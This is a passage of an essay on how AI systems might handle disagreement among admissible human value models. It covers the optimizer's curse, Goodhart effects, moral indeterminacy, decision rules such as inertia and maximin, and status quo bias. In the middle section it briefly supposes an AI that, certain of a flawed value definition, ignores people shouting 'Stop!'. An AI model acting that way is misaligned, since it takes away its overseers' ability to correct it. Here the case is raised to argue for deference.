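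Chow's rule sets its threshold according to how bad declining would be. For the town, the harm includes every month without a clinic, and how bad that is depends on the values that the models disagree about. Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, calls such thresholds institutional decisions, not objective truths, and notes that small changes to them can greatly change what a system may do. In his simulation, a cautious policy and an aggressive one have nearly equal average results, but the cautious one breaks a safety limit in about 2% of runs and the aggressive one in about 8%. An institution that tolerates violations in 1% of runs would allow neither policy, one that tolerates 5% would allow only the cautious policy, and one that tolerates 10% would allow both. The simulation keeps values fixed and varies only what happens in the world, so unsettled values would make choosing a threshold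 even harder.

The default trigger compares only rankings, so it needs no threshold for the spread. But it gives every model a veto. If the designers added a fourth model that ranked empty land above everything else, the town could build nothing on the plot. More models also mean more accidental vetoes. If each of 100 models independently has a 1% chance of rejecting a good plan by mistake, all 100 will accept only about 37% of good plans. Cohen and Hutter cite an experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

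Their agent ignores its least probable models, which limits the vetoes. Designers can do something similar by removing value models that fit people's considered judgments worse than others do, since those aren't admissible. They have to be careful, because a model that looks odd to them might represent the values of a minority. When models fit equally well, designers may have no probabilities to use in choosing which one to ignore. A majority vote would stop a single model from vetoing a plan, but it would allow plans that some admissible value functions rank below the default.

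### When there is no safe default

Falling back to the default is cautious only if the default is acceptable. Suppose rubbish is piling up in the town's streets and spreading disease. Every model scores leaving the plot empty at −9, and the best available plan is the waste dump, which still scores −3. The objection trigger blocks the dump, so the plot stays empty, which is worse. The default trigger allows the dump because every model ranks it above leaving the plot empty.

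The default trigger fails when the models disagree about the default itself. Suppose a computer running a thousand copied minds will lose power tonight unless an AI connects a generator, and the models disagree about whether keeping the copies running is better than letting them stop. The AI lets them stop if its default is to do nothing, but connects the generator if its default is to keep existing systems running. The models and their scores are the same in both cases, so the designers decided the outcome when they chose the default.

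Steiner said he would trust a good AI to look at very strange situations and then avoid them. But as the reader who had summarized his post replied, sometimes every option is unfamiliar, so the AI can't avoid them all.

Asking people is often a better fallback than doing nothing, but they need time to answer, and the power fails tonight. They may also disagree about the copies, in which case the result depends on whom the AI asks. Designers could instead choose a default that keeps both options open, such as saving the copies to disk before the power fails. This would probably be acceptable under more of the models, but not under any that count an indefinite pause as a death.

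## How does caution about unsettled values differ from caution about noisy measures?

Value models can disagree because of noise, meaning that each one measures the same thing inaccurately, just as several cheap thermometers in one room give different readings. They can also disagree because of indeterminacy, meaning that nothing about people determines which model is right. Noise is much better understood than indeterminacy. An AI that abstains whenever its models disagree treats the two alike, but they call for different kinds of caution.

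### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a charity estimates how much good each of ten projects would do and funds the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, part of the winner's lead probably comes from an overestimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that anyone who takes the winning estimate at face value should expect to be disappointed. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their figures for equally good options whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. On average, the winning estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations with three options and by 1.54 with ten.

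The proof also covers options that aren't equally good. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as high as the best option's error. The best option's error averages zero, so the chosen option's error can't average less than zero.

When some estimates are noisier than others, picking the highest one can lead to a bad decision as well as an over-optimistic estimate. The statistician Andrew Gelman writes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the problem is the over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision, which is right when all the estimates are equally noisy. In an example from Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, five actions are worth $10 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Five other actions lose $20 each, and their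 errors have a standard deviation of $100. Someone who picks the highest estimate will choose a losing action about nine times in ten.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one would have expected before making it. Suppose the true values of the options have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, a single measurement has an error variance of 1, and everything is normally distributed. If n independent measurements of an option have an average score of s, its expected true value is

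s / (1 + 1/n).

A single score of 4 therefore implies an expected value of 2. If nine measurements average 4, the expected value rises to 3.6. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage, because it pulls extreme scores back towards the mean. It can also change which option is best. An option with nine measurements averaging 3 has an expected value of 2.7, so it is better than the option with a single score of 4.

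The correction depends on its assumptions. If all nine measurements share the same error, averaging them doesn't reduce it, and the expected value is still 2. This could easily happen with reward models trained on the same data. Ben-Haim asks where the prior probabilities are supposed to come from, and according to Arbital, an AI searching a very large set of options will tend to find the ones for which those probabilities are wrong.

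### When harder optimization stops helping

With normal distributions, shrinkage lowers every high score but keeps equally noisy scores in the same order. With other kinds of error, a higher score can indicate a lower true value. In *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied a score that equals an option's true value plus an independent error. They asked how good the top-scoring options are as selection becomes stricter.

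| True values | Errors | Average true value as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to where it started |

Under a power law, doubling the size of a large error makes it rarer only by a fixed factor, so enormous errors are not very rare. Suppose the density of errors falls with the fourth power of their size, and the selector keeps only options that score above 10. Among the options that pass, those with a true value of 0 score 15 on average, and those with a true value of 1 score 14.5. The worse options needed larger errors to pass, and under a power law, the larger the error an option needs, the further its score tends to exceed the threshold. This problem disappears if the true values also follow a power law with a sufficiently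 thicker tail than the errors, because an extreme score then usually reflects an extremely good option.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough warning based on the power-law case. If a score has a correlation of 0.9 with the true value, selecting more strictly than the top 49% may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These limits are not universal, and in one of their examples the harm starts only under much stricter selection.

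The results also change when errors depend on true values. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, found that when true values and errors are both normally distributed and true values vary more, stricter selection keeps raising true value even if the two are correlated. In another example, large errors occur mostly on options with little true value, and stricter selection drives true value down to its minimum. Thinner-tailed errors make it fall faster in this example, so knowing how heavy the tail is isn't enough to predict how selection affects true value.

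Averaging several scores protects less against heavy-tailed errors than against normally distributed ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that the average has a tail as heavy as that of the heaviest-tailed score in it.

Noise alone can therefore justify stopping short of the highest score, as a quantilizer does, even if human values are completely settled. But every calculation so far has assumed that there is a true value for the score to measure, and there isn't one if values are unsettled.

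### A forgotten promise and a borderline one

In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams describes a voter who told Mary at a party that she would vote for her as party president, and later learned that Fred's policies are much better. In one version, the voter can't remember whether she promised, so she might ask a friend who overheard the conversation. In the other, she remembers exactly what she said, but her words were ambiguous, and she was neither clearly sober enough to make a promise nor clearly too drunk. She already knows everything her friend could tell her. Williams observes that wondering, hoping and gathering evidence all seem out of place when a person knows there is no fact to discover.

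Admissible value functions are like the borderline promise. On the number line, function A gives outcome 3 a score of 3, and function B gives it −1. More precise measurement would only make an AI more certain of these two scores. No measurement can rule out either function, because both are admissible.

### What each kind of caution responds to

Caution about noise should be stronger when errors are large compared with the real differences between options, or when they have heavy tails. Caution about unsettled values should depend on how much the admissible functions disagree about the options. Noise and disagreement can vary independently. Doctors may have very noisy evidence about whether a new drug cures a painful disease, even though everyone agrees that a cure would be good. An AI might perfectly predict what a world of copied minds would be like and still find no settled answer about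 whether that world is better than the present.

More measurements should reduce caution about noise, and so should checking past scores against how things turned out. Neither is a reason to relax caution about unsettled values. That caution could relax if designers discovered that a question was never indeterminate, for example because they had overlooked a considered judgment that settles it. People's values could also change. If a society came to treat copied minds as persons in law and in everyday life, an unsettled question about them might become settled. But a persuasive AI could cause such a change itself, so designers shouldn't automatically let the change relax the AI's caution.

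Arbital describes a related danger, in which designers give an AI a flawed definition of human values in terms of the human brain. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it is cautious and treats people's objections as evidence. Later it scans a brain and becomes certain that, by this flawed definition, people most want heroin. When people shout "Stop!", it learns nothing new about the definition, so it carries on.

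Making an AI's uncertainty about its target impossible to resolve doesn't give it a reason to stop when people object. If no evidence could change its view of the target, their objections couldn't either. An AI that classes a question as indeterminate therefore needs some other reason to stop. It could treat an objection as evidence that it has misclassified the question, or its designers could require it to obey.

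An average is often a good summary of noisy measurements, because independent errors tend to cancel out, but it is a poor summary of conflicting values. Williams reports an argument from the philosopher Ruth Chang about someone torn between giving to an arts charity and giving to a homeless charity. The person is still torn after an extra penny is added for one charity, though the penny would settle the matter if the difficulty were that the two options had exactly equal expected value.

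The same problem arises on the number line. An AI that maximizes the average of A and B is indifferent between 1 and 3, so even the smallest bonus at 3 would make it choose 3. Chang's donor could still be uncertain despite this argument, since a person can be uncertain without having a single precise probability. But the argument does count against using an average, and philosophers have proposed other rules for choosing under indeterminacy.

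The two kinds of caution also differ in why a novel outcome is worrying. If the concern is noise, the problem is that there is little data about the outcome, and a pilot study or a good simulation should reduce the worry. When values are unsettled, the worry can remain even with perfect data, because people may not have settled judgments about such an outcome. Novelty isn't bad in itself in either case, and neither kind of caution is a reason to reject a new cure once the evidence shows that it works.

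### Could there be a hidden answer?

The strongest challenge to this distinction is epistemicism, the view that vague terms have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. Gamester (2025), in *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness*, illustrates it with Miriam Schoenfield's example of Darryl, who is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. It is permissible for him to look away for one second but not for five minutes. According to epistemicists, looking away stops being permissible at an exact number of microseconds.

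Williams explains the philosopher Timothy Williamson's account of our ignorance. The boundary of a word like "blue" depends on how the whole community uses it, and slightly different usage would have put the boundary elsewhere. Someone who guesses the boundary correctly could therefore easily have been wrong, so the guess isn't knowledge. If this is true of "better", then either A or B is the correct value function, and the borderline promise is another case of ignorance.

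An AI could then treat unsettled values as it treats other uncertainties, perhaps by averaging. If it gives A a probability of 0.6, outcome 3 has an expected value of 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.4. Both functions give outcome 1 a value of 1, so the AI moves to outcome 3. If it gives A a probability of 0.4, outcome 3 has an expected value of only 0.6, so the AI stays at outcome 1. By hypothesis, no evidence can show which probability is better. Epistemicism would make averaging easier to defend, but it would not give designers the probabilities it requires.

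Even averaging is disputed. Williams distinguishes uncertainty about facts, such as what a button does, from uncertainty about which outcomes are good, and thinks expected-value calculations should include only the factual kind. If the choice between A and B is a question about what is good, the AI ought to go to 3 if A is correct and to 1 if B is correct, but it can't know which is correct. Williams is inclined to treat vagueness in moral rules as factual uncertainty if epistemicism is true, but he knows of no compelling argument either way.

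Williamson's explanation fits moral words badly. Two communities might both use "permissible" to guide action and assign blame, but one might apply it by weighing consequences and the other by following Kant's rules. When their members argue about whether an act is permissible, they seem to disagree about morality, not just use words differently. This suggests that even large changes in usage don't move the boundary of "permissible". Small changes might still move it slightly, but Williams thinks the argument applies equally to communities that differ only about borderline cases.

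Dougherty's *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics* describes further objections. If usage fixed the boundary, someone facing a moral dilemma could resolve it by asking a linguistic anthropologist how her community uses the word "wrong", which seems absurd. An AI with complete records of human speech could report usage very accurately, but few people would accept its statistics on the word "person" as proof that deleting a copied mind is harmless. Some philosophers also argue that moral facts must be knowable to guide action.

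These objections don't refute every form of epistemicism. Dougherty notes that, however people use moral words, those words might refer to real moral kinds whose exact boundaries nobody knows. An epistemicist who holds this view doesn't need Williamson's explanation, but does need another reason to think that nobody could ever find the boundaries.

### Resistance to inquiry

Gamester proposes that to think a moral question is indeterminate is to think that the non-moral facts don't justify an answer either way. This account doesn't begin with hidden boundaries. If Batman doesn't know whether the Joker's button is connected to explosives, he can't tell whether pressing it would be wrong, but the facts would justify an answer if he knew them. In Darryl's case, no further fact about the park or the child would justify calling 30 seconds of inattention either permissible or wrong.

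Gamester says that a moral claim is determinately true if it is the only stable verdict that any reasonable inquirer could in principle reach. If neither the claim nor its denial meets this test, the question is indeterminate. He designed the account for expressivists, who think that moral judgments express attitudes such as disapproval rather than describe moral facts. It is also useful for thinking about AI, because it explains indeterminacy in terms of what inquiry could achieve.

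Gamester sees two ways to fit epistemicism into this picture. The first is to say that a question isn't genuinely indeterminate if hidden facts justify an answer. The second is to call a question indeterminate when the *knowable* facts don't justify an answer. On the second reading, Williamson and his opponents can agree about which questions inquiry can't settle and disagree only about whether those questions have unknowable answers. An AI that stopped expecting data to resolve them would be right whether or not such answers exist, although the two sides could still disagree about averaging.

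The hard part of the definition is the word "reasonable". Gamester imagines Fran, who thinks that young children's freedom is well worth the extra risk when their parents look away. People who call Darryl's case indeterminate must say that Fran is mistaken. Designers would have to make similar judgments about whose views count as reasonable, and a generous standard would make many more questions indeterminate than a strict one.

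### Can more data separate the two causes?

A gap between two models' scores can come from noise, indeterminacy, or both. Suppose each model learns the value of outcome 2 from n noisy judgments, each with an error variance of 50. If both models are learning the same function, the average squared gap between their scores is 100/n. If one is learning A, which gives outcome 2 a score of 2, and the other B, which gives it 0, the average squared gap is 4 + 100/n.

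| Judgments per model | Both learning A | One learning A, one learning B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 14 |
| 100 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 4.1 |

Unsettled values and noisy measures look similar with ten judgments but are easy to tell apart with a thousand. To apply this test to the ten reward models that disagreed after training on the same data, researchers could train them on much larger samples and check whether their scores converge.

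However, a lasting gap shows only that more data of the same kind won't help. It doesn't prove indeterminacy. If all the judgments concern outcomes below 1, where A and B are identical, more of them will never close the gap at 2, but a single question about outcome 2 might show that people firmly agree with A.

Agreement between models can also be misleading. Models with the same bias toward simple rules might all learn A and miss B. Training data in which people have to pick one option can also hide indeterminacy. If 60% of people who find two outcomes incomparable pick the first, every model trained on a large enough sample will predict with high confidence that people slightly prefer it.

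Better questions would help more than larger samples. Designers could give people the relevant facts, let them discuss a case, and allow them to answer that it is borderline. Dougherty notes that people won't argue for long about whether a one-year-old cat is a kitten, because they will soon agree that it is borderline. Similar agreement about a moral question would be good evidence that the question is indeterminate. If informed people kept giving opposite answers, the result would be harder to interpret, since one side might be wrong.

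Even this test has a limit for the most unfamiliar outcomes. For example, people's answers about copied minds might change once they had lived alongside some. The most informative experiment would therefore be to create a few, but that would bring about the situation people don't yet know how to judge.

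## If there is no fact about which outcome is better, why be cautious?

When measurements are noisy, caution makes sense because the option with the best score may be worse than the others. This reason doesn't apply when values are unsettled. If there is no fact about whether a world of copied minds is better than the present, an AI that creates one hasn't chosen the worse outcome, and neither has an AI that refuses to. Boldness therefore seems as permissible as caution.

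In everyday life most people would accept this reasoning. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, describe someone who can't decide between bowling and a picnic. A ten-cent rise in the tram fare to the picnic wouldn't settle the choice, just as an extra penny for one of Chang's charities didn't. They find it very plausible that a rational person who knows the outcomes must choose a maximal option, meaning one that isn't worse than any other. If that is the only requirement, the person may choose either. On the number line, where value functions A and B agree up to 1 and then A rises while B falls, every outcome from 1 to 3 is maximal, so that requirement alone would let an AI stop anywhere in that range.

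However, even if there is no fact about which outcome is better, it doesn't follow that choosing either one is definitely not a mistake. Whether the choice is a mistake may also be indeterminate. Dougherty (2013), in *Vague Value*, gives the example of saving a friend when the same effort could have saved several strangers. Saving the friend is permissible if there are a few strangers and wrong if there are very many, and thirteen may be a borderline number. If it is, then it is indeterminate whether someone who lets thirteen strangers die to save a friend has done wrong.

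### Making up one's mind

On Williams's theory, a person in such cases may choose any option that isn't determinately wrong, so the voter who made a borderline promise to Mary may vote for either candidate. But she has to make up her mind, which involves more than tossing a coin. If she votes for Mary, she judges that her words at the party were a promise, and she resolves to treat similar words as a promise in future.

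He defends this freedom by arguing that nobody neutral can criticize her choice. To blame her for voting for Fred, a critic would have to say that she did promise Mary her vote, and so take a side on a question that has no determinate answer.

Williams still thinks she should feel uneasy. She could just as easily have decided the other way, so her method was unreliable, even though she did the right thing by her own standards. A moral person avoids deciding like this when there is an alternative. In his example, someone has promised to bring a bower bird something blue, and can bring either a blue spoon or a fork on the border between blue and green. The theory permits both, but a moral person brings the spoon, because only the spoon definitely keeps the promise.

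This gives an AI some reason to be cautious, provided that caution is acceptable under both A and B. If an action is wrong only when it leaves the world worse than it is now, stopping at 1 is acceptable under both, while going to 3 is acceptable only under A, so the AI should stop at 1. But if the AI must bring about the best outcome it can, stopping at 1 is wrong under A and going to 3 is wrong under B, so neither option is acceptable under both. The argument for caution therefore needs some reason to treat making things worse differently from failing to make them better.

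### Steiner's answer: there is no hidden paradise

Steiner argues in *Goodhart* that we have nothing to gain by being bold. He says that the whole notion of human preferences breaks down in the strange states where models of those preferences disagree, "which is bad", and that no "indescribable heavenworld" lies hidden there.

His view that there are no true values beyond the models rules out a hidden paradise, but it also rules out a hidden hell. If he is right, no further fact could make outcome 3 either wonderful or terrible. And function A, which fits people as well as B does, gives outcome 3 the highest score on the line, so outcome 3 is a heaven according to one acceptable model.

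Whether breakdown is bad depends on what breaks down. An AI might alter people so much that it no longer made sense to say they wanted anything. Probably every admissible value function ranks that below the present, since people care about being able to form and pursue their own aims. In a world with copied minds, the original people could still want things as before but disagree about what the copies are worth. Their preferences would not have collapsed, and the new world would be unjudged rather than bad. Steiner's phrase covers both cases, but his verdict applies only to the first.

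A discussion under the post suggests a better version of the argument. People may have preferences about how an AI should interpret their preferences, and one may be that it shouldn't push the world to extremes where its models of their preferences give strange results. Views like this help determine human values. If they are firm and widely shared, every admissible value function has to reflect them, so going to those extremes is determinately worse. This would be a good reason for caution, but it would also mean that the comparison was settled after all. The argument also depends on what people actually want. Many would probably object to an AI that remade the world in ways they couldn't evaluate, while others might welcome some of the strangeness.

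### Outcomes that some value functions count as catastrophes

Another reply is that the possible harm is too serious to ignore. Function B ranks outcome 3 below the present, and B is as admissible as A. Similarly, if some admissible functions count deleting a million copied minds as a million deaths, it seems reckless to delete the minds just because nothing makes those functions correct.

Williams mentions, but doesn't develop, a principle that would support this reaction. Under "moral safety", if it would be wrong to bring something about, it is also wrong to risk bringing it about. Extending this to indeterminacy means reading prohibitions as widely as possible, so an AI shouldn't delete the copies.

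Refusing can also count as a catastrophe. Under a function that values happy copied minds as much as people, failing to create a trillion of them might be the greatest loss in history. On the number line, moving from 1 to 3 gains 2 points under A and loses 2 under B, so the stakes are the same under both. The only difference is that B ranks 3 below the present, while A doesn't rank 1 below it.

Many people think that the duty not to kill is stricter than any duty to create happy people. If every admissible function includes that view, then the extended principle forbids deleting the copies without requiring anyone to create more. But that view is a moral claim that has to come from people's values, because it doesn't follow from indeterminacy alone. It also doesn't support keeping the world familiar in general, because if the copies already exist, it favours keeping them, however strange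 a world with copies may be.

### Waiting for values to settle

An AI that stops at 1 can still go to 3 later, but it may not be able to come back from 3. This matters if people's values might settle in the meantime. Suppose that nobody can undo a move to 3, that people will eventually settle on either A or B, and that waiting until they do loses d in value.

| | People settle on A | People settle on B |
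|---|---|---|
| Go to 3 now | 3 | −1 |
| Stop at 1, then choose | 3 − d | 1 − d |

Waiting loses d if people settle on A and gains 2 − d if they settle on B. If the probability that they settle on A is p, waiting is better on average when d is less than 2 × (1 − p). That limit is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0.2 when p is 0.9. Since p is an ordinary probability about what people will come to think, evidence can help estimate it. This makes the reply easier to apply than averaging over A and B while treating each as possibly the hidden truth.

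Values can settle without new facts. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* discusses a student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and looking after his mother. Even if he had known exactly what each choice would lead to, he might have found neither better. He could still come to prefer one by deliberating, and partly change who he was in the process. A society that argued for a generation about copied minds might settle its values in a similar way.

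People might also never agree, in which case waiting has drawbacks and produces no verdict. Designers could set a deadline, but if it passes without agreement, the AI faces the original choice again. It is also unclear why a later verdict should take precedence over the present one. People who grow up in a world that an AI has held at 1 may come to favour B partly because 1 is all they know.

The table also depends on the move to 3 being permanent. If people could easily return from 3, an AI could go there first and come back if they settled on B. The reply therefore supports caution about irreversible changes, including familiar ones such as the extinction of a species. It gives little reason to avoid a strange experiment that people can end. It also fails when an option is about to expire, because waiting is then irreversible too.

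### Who has the authority to choose?

Even if neither choice is a mistake, it may matter who makes it. If a couple has no settled view about whether to move abroad, their estate agent still isn't entitled to sell their house. The couple can object to the sale without claiming that staying would have been better.

When an AI chooses between unsettled options, a neutral critic can object that the choice wasn't the AI's to make, even though the critic can't say that the AI chose the wrong outcome. A powerful AI's decision also has much larger effects than a voter's, which governs her own future promises. If an AI decides that copied minds are persons and acts on that everywhere, it has answered the question for everyone.

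An optimizer can do this without anyone noticing. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* points out that self-driving cars typically choose a path by adding up scores for safety, comfort and progress, using weights that engineers set through testing, and that nobody claims those weights express a defensible view about how to distribute risk. It contrasts this with work by Bertsimas and colleagues on donated livers. Sharing livers over longer distances gives the sickest patients more equal access but increases transport time and the risk of damage. The researchers simulated hundreds of policies, identified those that another policy beat on every measure, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. An AI could do the same by rejecting any option that every admissible function ranks below the same alternative, and leaving the choice among the rest to people.

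A more carefully worded rule doesn't avoid the problem. Williams imagines that the value of an outcome to the bower bird is the number of blue things in it. The bird can make either one blue thing or two borderline blue things. Suppose the rule counts a thing only if it is true that the thing is blue. If borderline claims are neither true nor false, the two borderline things have a value of 0. If borderline claims are both true and false, they have a value of 2. If truth comes in degrees and each is blue to degree 0.6, their total is 1.2. Every version removes the indeterminacy, but the bird should make the one blue thing under the first and the two borderline things under the others. If the borderline cases were copied minds instead, designers who adopted one of these rules would be deciding how much copies count, while appearing to make only a technical choice about vagueness.

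To defer to people, an AI must understand that they can lack a preference. If an AI repeatedly forces someone to choose between two incomparable options, that person may pick one today and the other tomorrow. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that such a person looks irrational to an AI assistant that assumes people always have a preference. An assistant has less reason to let its user decide if it thinks the user is irrational and is confident that it knows what the user wants.

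Authority seems a better ground for restraint than the other replies, because it doesn't depend on the unsettled outcome being bad. But it restrains only the AI, and gives no reason to stop people from choosing 3 through a fair procedure. Stopping at 1 isn't neutral either, since 1 is the best outcome on the line according to B. An AI that stopped there for good would have given B's supporters everything they wanted. The AI avoids taking their side only if it leaves people able to go further.

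There may also be no time to ask. A self-driving car can't consult its passengers about every trade-off between their safety and a cyclist's. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* lists two alternatives to asking. The AI could pick at random, or it could revise its own objectives until it has a preference. Picking at random seems fine for choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but inappropriate for the choice Sartre's student faced. An AI that can revise its own objectives might do so in ways people would hate.

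### What different rules choose

An AI that has to act needs a rule for choosing when A and B conflict. The economist Truman Bewley proposed that people who can't settle on a single probability distribution keep to the status quo unless every distribution they take seriously favours a change. This rule, known as inertia, works just as well with value functions in place of probabilities. It is the same as the default trigger described earlier, with the current state of the world as the default.

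From 0, inertia permits any settled improvement, meaning any outcome short of 2. Suppose the AI goes to 1.9. A then favours only moves to the right and B only moves to the left, so the AI stays at 1.9, just as it would have stayed at 1 if it had gone there first. Inertia therefore protects the new position as firmly as the old one, even though 1.9 is outside the settled range.

Maximin chooses the option whose lowest score is highest. Beyond 1, B's score is always the lowest and it falls, so maximin picks 1. Bales and colleagues call this rule absurdly extreme for ordinary risks, since almost any action could end in disaster. If the worst possible result is the same for every action, maximin permits all of them. Likewise, if one admissible value function gives every available future the same terrible score, maximin can't choose between them.

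An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best available one, and minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The best outcome under A is 3, so the regret at x is 3 − x. The best outcome under B is 1, so beyond 1 the regret is x − 1. The larger of these is smallest where they are equal, at 2. The rule's choice also depends on what else the AI could do. If the line went up to 5, the rule would pick 3, and if it went up to 9, it would pick 5, which has a score of −3 under B. This rule therefore takes a more powerful AI further from the settled range.

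Averaging A and B with equal weights still leaves the AI indifferent between all outcomes from 1 to 3, and giving either function more weight makes the AI follow that function.

An AI that makes up its mind in Williams's sense adopts either A or B. If it has to do what is best, it goes to 3 or stops at 1. It can't choose 2, which is determinately not the best outcome because neither function ranks it best. This counts against minimax regret if the aim is to choose the best outcome. A compromise makes sense for someone who thinks that either A or B is correct and wants to limit the damage from guessing wrong, but here there is no fact about which is correct. It could still make sense as a bargain between people who hold A and people who hold B.

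| Rule | Outcome chosen, starting from 0 | Inside the settled range? |
|---|---|---|
| Any maximal option | Anywhere from 1 to 3 | Only at 1 |
| Inertia | Can go to 1.9 and stay there | Only if it stops by 1 |
| Maximin | 1 | Yes |
| Minimax regret | 2 | No |
| Equal averaging | Indifferent from 1 to 3 | Only at 1 |
| Making up one's mind | 1 or 3 | Only if it adopts B |

Only maximin guarantees that the AI stays in the settled range. Designers who prefer another rule need a separate reason to keep it there.

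### Putting the scores on a common scale

Even maximin's result depends on comparing A's scores with B's. As with the spread trigger, several rules give different answers if designers double all of B's scores or add 5 to them.

| Rule | Original scores | 5 added to B | B doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 1 | 3 | 1.33 |
| Minimax regret | 2 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Equal averaging | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 |
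| Inertia | Short of 2 | Short of 2 | Short of 2 |

Adding 5 to B's score makes it higher than A's everywhere, so the lowest score is always A's and maximin goes to 3. Doubling B's score makes averaging more cautious, but it makes maximin less cautious because B's scores just past 1 are now high. Inertia gives the same answer in every case because it uses only rankings.

One solution is to set the scale inside the settled range. A and B both give the present a score of 0 and outcome 1 a score of 1, so designers could treat those two points as fixed, as the freezing and boiling points of water fix a temperature scale. The original scores in the table already do this, and on that scale maximin picks outcome 1. But functions that rank outcomes the same way can still differ on how much better one outcome is than another. Two admissible functions might both rank clean water above dirty water but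 differ on whether clean water matters more than a longer life. Fixing the scale by the value of clean water could then give a different result from fixing it by the value of a longer life.

Some rules require less agreement than inertia does. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen, 2024), which is again about probabilities, notes that a unanimity test may be so demanding that it ranks only a once-in-a-generation basketball player above other young prospects. It proposes ranking one option above another if both its best case and its worst case are better. Suppose one value function scores a park at 5 and a school at 2, and a second scores the park at 1 and the school at 6. Unanimity gives no ranking, but the new rule favours the school, whose worst score is 2 against 1 and whose best is 6 against 5. The rule decides more cases than unanimity, but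 applying it to value functions requires a common scale. On the number line it makes no difference, because A's score is never below B's.

### Sure losses and sure gains

If an AI may choose any maximal option, several choices together can produce a definite loss. Suppose an AI at 1 moves to 2.5, which is better under A and worse under B. It then moves to 0.9, which is better than 2.5 under B and worse under A. Each move was permissible, but the AI has ended at 0.9, which both functions rank below 1. Bales and colleagues describe a version in which someone repeats a round of trades and pays ten cents each time, which decision theorists call a money pump.

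An AI with inertia avoids the loss by refusing the first move. An AI can also avoid it by making up its mind, since one that had adopted A would never go back from 2.5 to 0.9. Bradley argues in *Pick the sugar* that people with incomplete preferences can still be rational over a series of choices, and *why not subagents* describes a "Caprice Rule" that avoids such losses as long as the agent looks ahead. The threat of a money pump is therefore a reason to be consistent over time, but a bold AI could be consistent too.

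Inertia can also lead an AI to turn down sure gains. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) discusses choices, such as between bowling and a picnic, that stay unsettled even when one option is slightly improved, or "sweetened". His puzzle about sweetening is the starting point of *Hard Choices Made Harder*. In an adapted version, a town owns the left of two sealed envelopes. A fair coin toss decided which one holds funding for a clinic and which holds funding for a library, and the right envelope also contains a small cash bonus. Should an AI acting for the town swap?

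Suppose one value function scores the clinic at 4 and the library at 2, another scores them the other way round, and the bonus adds 0.2. Each envelope is equally likely to contain the clinic, so under both functions the town's left-hand envelope has an expected value of 3 and the right-hand one 3.2, which is a strong reason to swap. But if the town's envelope contains the clinic, swapping trades it for the library and a bonus, which the first function ranks lower. If it contains the library, the second function ranks the swap lower. An AI that requires the swap to be better under every function, however the coin landed, will therefore refuse the swap and the bonus.

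Hare leans towards prospectism, which compares the options' prospects under every coherent way of completing a person's preferences. These completions play the same role as admissible value functions, and all of them favour swapping. Bales and colleagues reject prospectism. They hold that an option is permissible if its result is no worse than the alternative's however things turn out, so the town may keep its envelope. *Hard Choices Made Harder* argues that no decision theory can satisfy all of a handful of plausible requirements for such cases.

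Refusing to swap looks worse than this dispute suggests when an AI makes many choices. Suppose it faces the same choice for a thousand towns, with a separate coin toss for each. Always swapping produces about the same mix of clinics and libraries as never swapping, plus a thousand bonuses. More than 99% of the time, both value functions will rank the overall result of swapping higher.

Designers could fix this by applying inertia to expected values, so that the AI makes a change whenever the expected value improves under every function. But the AI would then also accept gambles on unsettled outcomes. Suppose it starts at 0 on the number line and can take a gamble with a 60% chance of ending at 1 and a 40% chance of ending at 3. The expected value is 1.8 under A and 0.2 under B, both better than the present, so the AI takes the gamble even though 3 is worse than 0 under B. An AI that required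 every possible result to be acceptable under every function would refuse this gamble, but it would also leave the bonus in the envelope.

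## Is anchoring on the present world a status quo bias?

An AI with inertia leaves the world as it is unless every admissible value function favours a change, and some impact penalties grow as the world moves further from its present state. A critic could say that designers who use these methods are copying a human failing, status quo bias. People often prefer an arrangement because it already exists, and would have preferred a different one if they had started with it.

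### Experiments on the status quo

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, tested for this tendency by giving a questionnaire to 486 students. They defined the status quo as doing nothing or sticking with a current or previous decision, and tested whether people choose it more often than the standard economic model of rational choice predicts. In one question, students had to invest an inheritance in a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Some students chose from a neutral list, while others read that much of the money was already in one of the four and that the tax and fees for switching were insignificant.

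| Version of the question | Students who chose municipal bonds |
|---|---|
| The money is already in municipal bonds | 47% |
| Neutral list | 32% |
| The money is already in something else | 21% |

Only 19 students saw the first version, but in 46 of 66 such comparisons, an option was most popular as the status quo, less popular on a neutral list, and least popular when something else was the status quo. *Revisiting status quo bias* repeated four of the questions with two groups of more than 300 Americans and found strong support for the bias in three of them.

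In another question, students divided scarce water between a town and its farmers after reading how much a previous official had given the town. They gave the town an average of 153,000 acre-feet when that amount was 100,000, and 200,000 when it was 300,000, although all the other information was the same. A penalty on distance would similarly pull choices toward the previous amount.

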